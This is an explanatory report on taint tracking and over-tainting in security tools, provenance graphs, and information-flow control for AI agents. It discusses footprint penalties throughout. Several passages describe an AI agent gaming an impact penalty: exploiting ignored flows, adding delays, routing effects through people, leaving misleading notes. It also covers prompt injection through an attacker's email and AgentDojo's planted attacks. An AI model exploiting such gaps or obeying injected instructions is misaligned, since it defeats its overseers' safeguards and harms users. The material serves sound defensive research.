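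Without this rule, a mark is easy to lose. If `same` is a table that holds 0 at position 0, 1 at position 1, and so on, then `copy = same[secret]` produces an exact copy of the secret without the mark. Ordinary programs do something similar whenever they use a table to convert text from one format to another.

Al-Saleh and Crandall observed the effect of such losses by running marked programs from a CD and measuring how much the marked data influenced the processor. Their tracker can follow addresses and branches because its marks have a strength that fades, rather than being just present or absent. With the rules for addresses and branches switched off, it still detected some influence when the computer copied a program from the CD and ran it. When the computer had to unpack a compressed program first, the influence was barely perceptible.

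However, some of the rule's marks are misleading. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives the example of a table with the same item at every position. The address makes no difference to the value, but the rule marks the value anyway.

The problem is worse when one address leads to another. Operating systems keep many of their records in linked lists, where each record contains the address of the next:

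```
record = first[key]
while record is not empty
    item = record.contents
    record = record.next
```

Because `key` is marked, the address of the first record is marked too. The program uses that address to fetch the address of the second record, which also becomes marked, and so on to the end of the list. If the list has a thousand records, one keystroke marks the contents of all of them as the program reads them. Al-Saleh and Crandall also found that programs write many values once and then read them repeatedly. A mark on such a value spreads further with each read.

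### The dispute over pointer tainting

Keyloggers are malicious programs that secretly record what someone types. To catch one, a tracker can mark every keystroke and raise an alarm if marked data turns up in a program that shouldn't receive it. In 2009, Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that pointer tainting is fundamentally unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically. Without pointer tainting, the mark disappears at the layout table, so the stolen letters are no longer marked. Pointer tainting keeps the mark but also spreads it to innocent programs, which causes false alarms. They examined several ways to limit the spread, but most were impractical, still caused many false alarms, or weakened the tracker so much that it missed attacks.

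Al-Saleh and Crandall describe Panorama, a malware-analysis system that applied pointer tainting to every value read from memory. The marks didn't spread out of control in the applications its developers studied, but Al-Saleh and Crandall say this doesn't hold in general, especially if the tracker also passes marks through the addresses a program writes to.

Researchers also use the term "pointer tainting" for a defence against attackers who corrupt a program's memory. The defence described at the start of this report checks whether the target of a jump carries a mark. In *Defeating Memory Corruption Attacks via Pointer Taintedness Detection*, Chen, Xu and colleagues built attacks that get around such checks by compromising network programs without changing any data that controls jumps. For example, an attacker might change a pointer so that the program overwrites the record of a user's privileges.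 To stop this, a tracker can treat each address as a sink, checking it when the program uses it and raising an alarm if it came from the network. The tracker doesn't have to mark the values fetched through the address, so the marks don't flood memory as they do in the keylogger detector.

Such a check still has to allow ordinary lookups like `layout[key]`, where the address legitimately depends on input. *Real-World Buffer Overflow Protection for Userspace & Kernelspace* (Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis) uses the fact that a legitimate program combines the input with a valid pointer, such as the address where the table starts, while an attacker who injects a pointer supplies the whole address. The paper reports no false alarms with the GCC compiler or the Apache web server. On its own, this rule would not flag an input that points past the end of the table, because the program still combines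 it with a valid pointer.

*Tainting is not pointless* (2010), a reply to Slowinska and Bos by the same three researchers, argues that many of the criticisms apply only to malware analysis and not to protection against memory corruption, and that people had confused the two uses. This defends tainting as protection against memory corruption, but it doesn't answer the criticisms of the keylogger detector.

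Slowinska and Bos had been less dismissive of the second use from the start. They thought it might have some value on certain processors, though it would miss some attacks and would not suit the popular x86 family. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), they stood by their criticism but added the subtitle "But We All See the Point of Tainting". They also helped to build a fast taint tracker, and *Minemu*, their paper with Bosman, calls taint analysis a powerful way to detect memory corruption. The two sides therefore agreed that taint tracking is useful and disagreed mainly about whether checking pointers makes it a better defence.

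### Everything written inside a branch

The standard rule for implicit flows, which keeps a condition's mark in force until the paths rejoin, causes a similar problem. Hough and Bell show how badly this can go wrong in a short function that replaces plus signs with spaces:

```
for each position i in text
    choose by text[i]
        ' '  : stop with an error
        '+'  : result[i] = ' '
        other: result[i] = text[i]
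```

Suppose the text is "Hello+World" and each of its 11 characters has its own mark. Ideally, each character of the result would carry only the mark of the character it came from. A tracker that ignores branches marks ten characters correctly but leaves the space unmarked, because the program never copies anything from the plus sign.

The standard rule marks the space but also adds many unwanted marks. One of the three paths stops with an error, so the paths don't rejoin until the function ends. The mark from "H" therefore applies for the rest of the run. The mark from "e" is added to it, then the one from "l", until the final "d" carries all 11 marks. The result has 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 marks, and 11 of them are correct. A text of 1,000 characters would get 500,500 marks.

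Researchers have run into over-tainting in full-sized programs. Hough and Bell describe ConfAid, a tool for finding the setting that caused a program's failure. When it followed branches strictly, it flagged almost every setting. Penumbra, a tool for finding the inputs relevant to a failure, marked nearly all of about 15 million inputs in one application. Hough and Bell got similarly unhelpful results when they tested Penumbra. They say software engineering tools usually ignore branches for this reason, even though they then miss some real influences.

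The standard rule also misses influence when the path taken writes nothing, as with the fan on a cool day. To catch all influence, a tracker that sees only one run must assume that the other path could have changed anything, so a single `if` that depends on tainted data can saturate the whole memory in one step. Al-Saleh and Crandall point out that systems built to protect secrets must mark all data at every branch that depends on a secret, unless they have a separate analysis of the code.

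### Conflux, a narrower rule for branches

Hough and Bell think over-tainting happens because branches convey a different kind of relationship from copying and computing. Copying and computing show what happened in a particular run, but a branch also depends on what the program might have done instead. The small amount of information branches pass on doesn't fully explain the problem, because `y = x % 2` keeps only whether x is odd or even, yet users of taint trackers generally expect y to carry x's mark. Hough and Bell want a mark to show a strong relationship, where one specific condition led to a particular value.

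Their method, Conflux, passes a mark through a branch only if the program has found two values to be equal. Bao and colleagues had already proposed restricting the rule to equality tests. Conflux also marks only what the program can write when the values are equal. In the "Hello+World" example, the plus sign's mark reaches only the space.

Loops need a further restriction on how marks spread. Hough and Bell's second function decodes the web text "%48%69%21" into "Hi!". Whenever it finds a percent sign, it writes one decoded character and moves `i`, its position in the text, forward two extra places. If `i` is marked because of the percent sign, the mark spreads to every later character, so the "!" gets marks from all three percent signs. Conflux doesn't mark `i`, because a percent sign found on another pass through the loop could have caused the same change to the same variable. It does mark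 the decoded character, because each pass writes to a different place in the result.

Hough and Bell evaluated Conflux on a benchmark made from popular Java programs. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of marks that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct marks that the tracker finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "Hello+World", the four approaches would score as follows.

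| Rule for branches | Marks | Correct marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 10 | 10 | 100% | 91% | 0.95 |
| Follow all of them until the paths rejoin | 66 | 11 | 17% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Follow only the plus-sign case until the paths rejoin | 16 | 11 | 69% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Conflux | 11 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Conflux had the highest F1 score in 43 of the benchmark's 48 tests, ahead of existing rules, including an earlier attempt to reduce over-tainting. This is good evidence that it balances the two kinds of error better than they do, at least in ordinary Java programs. But a rule can score well and still miss something important. In the table, ignoring branches scores 0.95 even though it misses the only character that the function changed. The score also depends on which marks the researchers consider correct, and Hough and Bell acknowledge that over-tainting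 has no single definition because different applications need to track different relationships.

Conflux is precise because it ignores some real influence. The fan program from the start of this report tests `reading > 30`, which is not an equality test, so Conflux would leave `fan` unmarked and the check at the motor would find no mark. With `if x == 1 then y = 1 else y = 0`, Conflux would mark y when x is 1 but not otherwise, even though a y of 0 reveals that x is not 1.

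A program can even use this gap to copy a whole number without its mark:

```
copy = 0
while copy < secret
    copy = copy + 1
```

The loop stops when `copy` equals `secret`. The program never copies the secret, computes with it or tests whether it equals anything, so `copy` stays clean, although the standard rule would mark it as tainted.

### Taint explosion in static analysis

All these trackers watch a program as it runs. A static analysis examines the code without running it, so it has to allow for every possible run. Before it can pass on marks, it needs a pointer analysis to work out the set of objects each pointer could refer to. If the program writes marked data through a pointer, the static analysis marks every object in that set. Das, Bose and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Pruning*, warn that when these sets are too large, taint quickly spreads to most of the program's objects,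 which they call taint explosion.

In one example, a program has four blocks of memory and a function that receives two of them and returns one, depending on a setting. The program calls this function twice, with a different pair each time, and each call always returns the same block from its pair. But the static analysis doesn't distinguish between the calls, so it treats the first call as if it could return any of the four blocks. When the program stores a user's input in the returned block, the analysis marks all four, although the input reaches only one. The program later uses values from these blocks as positions in an array, which is dangerous if an attacker chose the values. The analysis issues five warnings, but only two are about real bugs.

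Checking a large program for bugs can produce more warnings than people can review. Das and colleagues report that by May 2022 Coverity, a popular static bug detector, had issued 47,038 warnings about one version of the Linux kernel, of which 9,137 were still outstanding.

One remedy is to run the program many times and use the observed behavior to shrink the sets. One version of the analysis starts only from relationships observed in these runs. It reduced the number of warnings by up to 56% on 12 test programs, but found only 15 of 20 known bugs across all the programs in the study. A more cautious version returns to the original, larger sets for code that no run has reached. It reduced warnings by up to 36% and found 19 of the 20 bugs. The first version removed more false warnings but could miss bugs in code that the tests had never run.

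An agent with a footprint-size penalty faces the same difficulty, because it has to estimate its effects before it acts. Suppose the household robot expects the owner to give the box to one of four neighbours but doesn't know which. If it counts everyone it might affect, it marks all four and anyone they might talk to. It could weight each neighbour by probability, which would reduce the count but require reliable probabilities. Or it could consider only neighbours the owner has visited before, but that would leave out anyone she visits for the first time.

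### From sinks to footprints

The dispute over pointer tainting shows that the usefulness of the same marks depends on the question. A defence against memory corruption only has to check whether an attacker supplied a particular address, so it can tolerate marks elsewhere. A keylogger detector has to identify which programs received the keystrokes, so stray marks in innocent programs make its results useless. A footprint-size penalty is even more vulnerable, since every stray mark changes the total. To apply this lesson from computer security, the penalty's designers would need to ask a more specific question, such as whether the robot has affected the smoke alarm's ability to ring.

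They could also use a narrower propagation rule, but the agent would then have a reason to exploit whatever the rule ignores. Al-Saleh and Crandall assume that attackers can't run code written specifically to remove marks, and they don't claim that their tracker would work otherwise. An agent that is penalised for every mark violates this assumption even if nobody intends it to, because it searches for plans that score well, and plans that leave fewer marks score better.

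The gaps in the rules for programs have household equivalents. If a rule ignored influence through addresses, the robot could do damage by selecting something that already exists, such as a cleaning programme stored in the oven years ago, and the dinner this ruined would stay unmarked. If a rule ignored branches, the robot could leave the owner a misleading note, and nothing she decided to do after reading it would count as affected. If a rule followed only exact matches, the robot could open a window until the room fell below 18 degrees and the heating came on, and it would not be penalised for the fuel.

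## Tracing an intruder's effects through system logs

After a break-in, an investigator has to work out what the intruder changed on a computer that other people were also using. A footprint-size penalty requires much the same measurement, except that the agent has to make it before acting. Tracking values inside each program would be more precise, but it requires modifying the programs and can slow them down by a factor of 2 to 10. Investigators therefore usually work from the operating system's log, which records events such as a program reading a file, opening a network connection or starting another program.

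*Backtracking Intrusions*, by King and Chen, describes BackTracker, a tool that turns these events into a graph. In such graphs, the nodes are processes (running programs), files and usually sockets (the endpoints of network connections). Arrows show where information could have flowed: from a file to a process that reads it, from a process to a file it writes, and from a process to any process it starts.

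A backward search starts from a symptom, such as a suspicious file, and reads the log from latest to earliest, collecting everything that could have affected the symptom. This should lead to the point where the intruder got in. King and Chen tested their tool on attacks against honeypots, which are computers set up for intruders to break into, and it highlighted the entry point each time. A forward search then starts from the entry point and collects everything the intruder's first action could have affected, which is that action's tainted set.

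### When every output depends on every earlier input

The log may show that a browser read from a hundred connections and wrote a file, but not which connection the file came from. The usual tools therefore treat each output of a process as depending on everything the process has read so far. As a process keeps running, this links each event to far more objects than were involved, a problem security researchers call dependence explosion.

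Suppose someone visits 100 web pages in one browser session and saves a file from every tenth page. The file from page 60 is malicious.

| | Under the usual assumption | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that could have produced the malicious file | 60 | 1 |
| Files that page 60 could have affected | 5 | 1 |
| Links between pages and files in the whole session | 550 | 10 |

The forward count depends heavily on timing. The malicious page's mark would have reached all ten files if the user had opened the page first, but only one if she had opened it last. A penalty based on this count would reward an agent for acting shortly before a program closes, regardless of what it did.

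Lee, Zhang and Xu staged a similar attack in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. Over 29 minutes, a user viewed 14 emails in a mail program and visited 11 websites in Firefox. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the user downloaded and ran a program that gave an attacker access to the machine. A backward search from that program produced a graph with 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections and 354 arrows. The program came through only one of the 225 Firefox connections that could have been its source.

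Timing didn't help identify the malicious connection. The connection Firefox used closest to when it wrote the file was to Google. Firefox queues files before writing them, and it exchanged data over 21 harmless connections between opening the malicious page and saving the file.

A forward search in another of their tests spread even further. About halfway through a 24-hour trial, an attacker broke into a machine and edited the command shell's history file, which records typed commands. Whenever the user logged in, a new shell read that file, so the search marked the shell, every program started from it and every file those programs used. The history file acted as a hub, like the price of electricity in the earlier example, and the search reached 348 processes and 512 files. The researchers' more precise method found only 4 processes and 1 file.

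### Splitting a process into units

That more precise method is BEEP, which relies on the loops in long-running programs. A browser or server spends most of its time in a loop, waiting for an event and then handling it. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs and found such a loop in all of them. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and assumes that an output depends only on what its own unit has read. If each page in the browser example has its own unit, the number of links falls from 550 to the correct 10.

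A single task can also run through several units. In the Apache web server, one part of the program accepts a request and puts it in a queue, and another part takes it out and answers it. BEEP has to link these two units without linking every unit that adds a line to the server's log. It observes a few practice runs and looks for instructions that use a different piece of memory each time, as they do when every request has its own record. It ignores instructions that keep using the same piece of memory, such as the one that holds the log. Of the 671 instructions in Firefox that could carry influence between units, BEEP classified only 12 as relevant.

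Each unit still influences the next through the shared log, since each reads what the last one left there. BEEP ignores this influence because it isn't useful for understanding an attack. Much of the gain in precision therefore comes from judging which influences matter to an investigator.

BEEP cut the graph for the email attack from 354 arrows to 23. Lee and colleagues also picked 100 files at random from a day's use of one laptop and traced each back. The average graph shrank from 786 arrows to 67, and for 74 of the files BEEP's graph was more than ten times smaller. The random choice of files makes this better evidence than the staged attacks. But the test compared only the sizes of the graphs, so it doesn't show whether BEEP left out any links that mattered.

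The history-file test shows how that could happen. BEEP produces a small graph because it treats reading the history as unrelated to the commands the user types later. If the user recalled a command that the attacker had altered and ran it again, that run would depend on the attacker's change, and BEEP would probably miss the connection.

*ProTracer*, by Ma, Zhang and Xu, uses similar units but passes taint between them. It writes to the log only when a unit changes a file or sends data, and it leaves out repeated events and temporary files that nothing else reads. It produced about 13 megabytes of log a day, less than 1.3% of what BEEP produced. A footprint-size penalty could ignore such temporary files too, but this wouldn't stop taint from spreading through the things that people and programs do use.

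Some of BEEP's developers later found problems with units based on loops. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues traced an attack through five minutes of Firefox use, with 11 tabs and 7 websites. The loop-based graph had thousands of nodes because every scroll and mouse movement created a new unit. The usual kind of graph for the same attack had a little over 500 nodes. Splitting processes into units can therefore remove false links and still increase a penalty based on footprint size.

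They also found that the chain of influence broke at a page where the user had clicked the Back button, because nobody had used that button in the practice runs. Lee and colleagues had reported that less extensive practice made little difference, but they had compared only larger and smaller samples of common uses.

With MPI, developers label the parts of a program's data that represent tasks, such as browser tabs, and the system then works out where the program switches between tasks. Most programs needed only two or three labels for each way of dividing them into tasks. An investigator can divide the same Firefox session by tab, website or window, and each division produces a different graph. Investigators can use several graphs, but a penalty requires a single number, so its designers would have to choose one division.

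A household has fewer natural boundaries than a program. A washing machine's cycle could be a unit, because little carries over from one load to the next. But the owner might read a note from the robot at breakfast and act on it in the evening. Her memory links the two events, as the queue does in Apache, but the robot can't inspect her memory. If the designers treat morning and evening as separate units, the robot can influence her evening without a penalty. If they treat them as one unit, everything she does after reading the note counts as affected, which brings back dependence explosion.

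### Marks that weaken with copying and delay

Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar argue in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* that companies can't rely on units, because software vendors don't ship programs with the extra instructions needed to record them. They also doubt ProPatrol, which infers the flows inside a program from a model, because it can need manual help and its optimistic assumptions about programs may fail during an attack.

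Their own system, Morse, uses ordinary logs and gives each process and file an integrity score from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.5 is suspicious. When a process p reads a file f, it takes the lower of the two scores:

p ← min(p, f).

When it writes to a file, the file's new score is

f ← min(p + a, f).

The attenuation, a, is the amount by which suspicion weakens as it passes through a process. For an ordinary, harmless program, a is 0.2. Suppose such a program reads a file with a score of 0 and writes a new one, which a second program reads before writing another, and so on. If each program writes immediately, the new files score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the third one counts as clean. Hossain and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an attacker would need a file that takes over one program and makes it write a file that takes over the next, and so on down the chain. They consider this extremely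 unlikely.

Suspicion also fades with time, which they call tag decay. A harmless program that reads suspicious data gradually returns to a score of 0.75, covering half the remaining distance every quarter of a second. If it starts at p₀, its score after t seconds is

p(t) = 0.75 − (0.75 − p₀) × 2^(−4t).

The researchers chose this rate because malicious data usually takes over a program within 50 to 200 milliseconds or not at all. Under the two rules together, if a program starts at 0 and reads nothing else suspicious, anything it writes more than about 180 milliseconds later counts as clean.

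In the browser example, suppose page 60 is the only suspicious page. The file saved from it immediately is suspicious, but the files saved later are clean, so the forward search finds one file instead of five. But Firefox can write a file well after opening the page it came from. If the delay exceeded 0.18 seconds and the browser read nothing else suspicious, the malicious file would count as clean too.

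An attacker could exploit both rules by adding delays or making extra copies, so Morse applies neither to programs it classifies as suspicious, such as those from an untrusted website. It weakens suspicion less for ordinary programs that a suspicious one has started. For these, a is 0.1 and the score never rises above 0.45, although the files they write can still become clean.

Hossain and colleagues tested Morse on records of attacks by an independent team working for DARPA, a US defence research agency. The data cover about 809 million events on Linux and FreeBSD computers. Attenuation and decay reduced the graphs of ten attacks from a total of 111,082 nodes to 2,833. The typical graph became about 35 times smaller, and the system raised about one-eleventh as many alarms. The researchers compared the results with the attackers' own account and found no relevant nodes missing.

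This is strong evidence that the rules help investigators, because other people designed the attacks. But one graph, for an attack that used a remote-login program with a hidden backdoor, still had nearly 2,000 nodes. The program stayed in use after the attack. A graph made within ten minutes of the attack had only about 20 nodes, so the marks had kept spreading despite attenuation and decay.

The settings also leave limited room for error. With an attenuation of 0.25 or more, data from the internet could pass through two programs and end up in a file that counted as clean, and Morse began to miss attacks. Industry also remains reluctant to adopt recent machine-learning methods despite their near-perfect reported accuracy, according to *ORTHRUS* (2025), a paper about detecting intruders from graphs of this kind.

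Attenuation could prevent saturation in a footprint-size penalty. In the earlier example where marks tripled at every step, a limit of two further steps would leave action A with 27 marks and action B with 540. At μ = 0.05, A would score 8.65 and B −15, so the agent would choose A.

But the agent could then cause the same effects less directly. Suppose it can bring about B by messaging one person, who writes to a second, who writes to a third, and that this lowers its task score by 1 point. If the penalty treats people as Morse treats harmless programs, it marks the three people and three messages, but not what the third person does. B then scores 12 − 1 − (6 × 0.05) = 10.7, which is better than A.

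Decay creates a similar incentive to work slowly. Malicious data usually has to take over a program quickly, but a person can act on advice years later. A penalty that decays would therefore be smaller for advice the owner follows next month than for advice she follows immediately, even if the harm is the same.

Designers could copy Morse's precaution and never weaken the marks on the agent's own tools or on programs it starts. But marks could still weaken when the agent's effects pass through other people or existing routines, such as a nightly backup that copies files. Hossain and colleagues think attackers would struggle to find a useful chain of such routines, and investigators can change the settings and search again within a second if they suspect one. A penalised agent would search for these chains whenever they improved its score, and its designers might not discover this until after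 it had acted.

### Rerunning the system without the intruder

Attenuation and decay rely on a guess about whether an influence has survived, but investigators can sometimes test this directly. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* gives the example of an attacker who changes a computer's password file. Every later login reads the file, so a forward search marks them all as affected. If investigators rerun those logins with the original file, the attacker can no longer get in, while legitimate users' sessions should go much as before.

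Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, use this idea in Retro, a system that undoes an attack while keeping everyone else's work. During normal use, Retro takes regular snapshots of the computer's files and records what each program does. Once an administrator has identified the intruder's first action, the repair has four steps:

1. Retro replaces the action with a harmless one and restores whatever it changed from a snapshot.
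2. It looks for later actions that used any of the restored things.
3. It checks whether each of these actions would now receive the same inputs as before. If so, it leaves the action's results alone.
4. If the inputs differ, it reruns the action and repeats the process for everything that action affected.

Suppose an attacker adds an account called eve to the password file before a legitimate user, Alice, logs in. The login program reads the whole file but needs only Alice's entry. Retro reruns the function that looks up this entry and gets the same answer as before, so it doesn't rerun the rest of her session. The log supplies the tainted set, and comparing inputs removes things that would have turned out the same anyway, which leaves a set close to the difference set.

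Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two recorded on a honeypot, two they had designed to be difficult, and six from an earlier paper on Taser, a recovery tool based on taint tracking. For the first four, they also measured how much Retro would have repaired without comparing inputs. The table gives the combined number of processes, library functions and files.

| Attack | Repaired without comparing inputs | Repaired after comparing inputs |
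|---|---|---|
| Changing the administrator's password | 724 | 7 |
| Erasing traces from the system's logs | 100 | 99 |
| Adding an account and altering a shared program | 874 | 190 |
| Replacing the remote-login program | 880 | 880 |

Without the comparison, replacing the program that everyone uses to log in appears to have only about 1.2 times the effect of changing one password. With the comparison, the ratio between the two counts is about 126, so a penalty based on the counts could favour the less disruptive action much more strongly.

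The six Taser attacks show how hard it is to get the same result by adjusting the propagation rule. Taser's broadest rule undid legitimate work in all six cases, and its narrowest rule missed part of the attack in four. None of its four rules handled more than three cases correctly. Retro repaired all six without either kind of error, but two of the repairs required a person's help.

However, some of the differences Retro finds may have little to do with the attack. Two computers agree on new random encryption keys each time they set up a secure login, so a rerun session would differ from the original even if the replaced login program had done nothing else. The 880 repairs in the last row may partly reflect these keys.

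Another harmless difference came from how the computer numbers its users. With eve's account gone, Alice would have received a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun her entire session. The researchers added a rule that keeps her original number if it is still available. They could do this because they noticed the problem and knew that the number didn't matter. The designers of a penalty would have to make similar decisions about many more features of the world.

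Recording enough information for these repairs slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. Retro also can't reverse effects outside the computer. If a user has seen incorrect output on her screen, Retro emails her a list of what would have been different. If a rerun program needs to communicate with another computer, an administrator may have to repeat the exchange by hand.

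Rerunning saves effort only when most actions produce the same results as before. This is common on a computer, because programs often use only a small part of what they read. Retro can stop following a change as soon as a program's inputs match those in the original run, much as differences die away in a network with K = 2. In a chaotic system, the two runs would keep diverging, and nearly every later action would have different inputs. Retro would then have to rerun almost everything, and comparing the runs would no longer narrow the set of affected actions.

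A household robot would face a further obstacle because it can't restore the household to an earlier state and rerun events from there. It would have to simulate what would happen with and without each action it was considering, whereas an investigator compares the recorded history with a single alternative. The results would also depend on how accurately the robot's model represented small differences.

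An agent that works entirely inside one computer is a more promising case. Its designers could start two copies of the computer from the same snapshot, give both the same random numbers, and let the agent act in only one. This becomes harder once other machines are involved. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) describes an early prototype that extends Retro to several machines, where it has to repair network connections and handle programs that run continuously. If the agent emails a person who then changes her plans, the designers can leave the email out of the second copy, but they can only guess what she would have done without it.

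## Security labels in systems of AI agents

People who run AI agents would rather block a harmful action than investigate it afterwards from a log. Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a language model to summarise her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, but one of the emails comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to forward her private mail. Information-flow control, a method from computer security, guards against this by labelling each piece of data with how secret it is and how far the agent can trust it. Before the agent uses a tool, such as the one that sends email, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy and blocks the call if it violates the policy.

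A security label is a taint mark with levels. When an agent combines data with different labels, the result gets their join, a label at least as restrictive as each of them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example with lists of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Each join can add restrictions but never removes any, so labels become more restrictive until the policy blocks harmless work.

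### Why agents accumulate labels

At every step, the program that runs an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including each web page and email the agent has fetched. Any of this text could influence the reply, and there is no code to show which parts did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating these influences inside a model as an open research challenge. As a precaution, Costa and colleagues' basic rule gives each reply the join of the labels on everything the model received. A single untrusted email then makes every later reply in the conversation untrusted.

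Labels can also outlast a conversation. Some agents keep a memory from one session to the next, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. If an agent saves a note about a secret document on Monday and retrieves it on Thursday, the label has to come back with the note.

In *APPA* (2026), a label consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust, and it can only become more restrictive during a run. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, it can change at most eleven times. Under the most restrictive label, nobody may read what the agent writes, and it can't be used where a policy requires trusted data. *APPA* keeps a separate label for each run, so one run's restrictions don't automatically apply to the others.

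Branches add further restrictions. In *SPA* (2026), every step inside a branch or loop takes on the label of the data that determines whether it runs. Costa and colleagues consider this standard rule for implicit flows too restrictive for most agents, because once an agent had read anything secret, it would essentially have to stop using any tool with publicly visible effects.

### Dividing the work among several agents

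One response is to split a task among different agents, much as investigators split a long process into units. An agent that never sees the secret data can keep its low label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much splitting tasks could achieve without any rule for lowering labels.

The simulator contains no language models. A task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of earlier ones. Most experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 20 calls and about 20 dependencies between them. The simulator randomly divided the calls among the agents, usually five, and designated some calls as sensitive.

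Each agent has a low or a high label, which changes according to

ℓ ← ℓ ⊔ ℓ′,

where ℓ is the agent's current label, ℓ′ is the label of whatever it receives, and ⊔ is the join. An agent's label becomes high if it makes a sensitive call, receives sensitive data or merely forwards such data to another agent. It then stays high for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the damage as

utility loss = high-label tool calls / all tool calls.

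The numerator includes the sensitive calls and every other call an agent makes while its label is high, so if four of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20%.

The researchers compared ten networks. A mesh links every agent directly to every other, and a ring links each agent to two neighbours. A star sends messages through a central orchestrator, and a hierarchy sends them through managers and a supervisor. Five others had random links. The last was an ideal network for each task, with a direct link wherever one agent needed another's output and no other links. Messages always took the shortest route.

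With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3. The mesh matched the ideal. Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and loss reached −0.96, so denser networks almost always had smaller losses. Networks with longer average routes tended to have larger losses, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Both correlations are strong, but they come from only nine networks.

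### Why denser links reduced the spread

Suppose five agents form a ring. Agent 1 looks up the payroll, and agent 3 needs the total. The message has to pass through agent 2, which is booking a meeting room. Agent 2's label becomes high, and all its later calls count towards the loss. In a mesh, agent 1 sends the total directly to agent 3, and agent 2 keeps its low label.

A related problem arises in the star, where the orchestrator makes no tool calls. A high label on the orchestrator can therefore increase the loss only by spreading to agents that receive later messages. The orchestrator is a hub, like the command history file that linked an intruder to hundreds of unrelated processes.

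In the random graphs discussed earlier, by contrast, extra arrows made taint spread further because each arrow was a dependency. In this simulation, a link only allows a message, and the agents send one only when the task requires it, so adding links shortens routes without creating new dependencies.

That assumption may not hold for real agents, which could use spare links to share information nobody needs. Gregory and colleagues mention the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents took unintended actions and communicated through shared channels. If agents communicate freely, a denser network could spread labels faster.

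### The loss that remains in an ideal network

Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because each agent handled fewer calls and a high label affected less unrelated work. But in a mesh, this increases the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. In the star, ring and hierarchy, adding agents mostly widened the gap from the ideal network, because messages passed through more intermediaries or the same few intermediaries passed messages to more agents.

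Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the loss in every network. It helped the ideal network most, which widened the gap between it and the others.

The ideal network also had some loss. With ten of the 20 calls sensitive, the loss can't fall below 50%. Agents that need sensitive results also acquire the high label, which then applies to their unrelated calls. Even if every call had its own agent, anything that depended on a sensitive result would still have a high label.

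The exact percentages may not carry over to real systems. Language-model agents choose what to tell each other and can change their plans, while the simulated agents follow random tasks with fixed dependencies. The loss also includes calls that a policy might allow, such as sending the payroll total to the payroll manager. Gregory and colleagues plan to test real agents next. Their conclusion that rearranging agents can't eliminate label creep is more reliable than the percentages, because it follows from the rule that labels never fall.

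### Hiding text from the planner

Costa and colleagues try to keep high-label data out of the conversation. Their system, FIDES, uses a language model called the planner to choose tools. If a tool returns data that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To forward three emails, the planner can put that name in a call to the messaging tool, and FIDES fills in the text. The emails can't influence the choice of tool because the planner never reads them.

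To produce a summary, a second model without access to tools reads the variable and stores the summary in a new variable. An attacker could still manipulate the summary, but not the decision to send it.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what the data contain, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer. The label records the type of answer, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. This is a limited form of declassification, based on the idea that an attacker can't fit a hidden instruction into one bit.

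The researchers tested FIDES without this restriction on answers. They used AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded against either agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
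|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. It did worse on travel, where the policy allowed many tools to use untrusted data and the planner struggled with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have written.

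FIDES also does not track implicit flows, so an agent that had read a secret digit could reveal it by calling a harmless public tool that many times. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, points out that FIDES's guarantee is weakest in systems that can easily turn data into such decisions.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

Another remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that had no influence on a reply. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced the model and then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply is about as useful as the first and can have a less restrictive label. If the estimate was wrong, the new reply may be worse, but it can't copy anything from the omitted messages because the model didn't see them.

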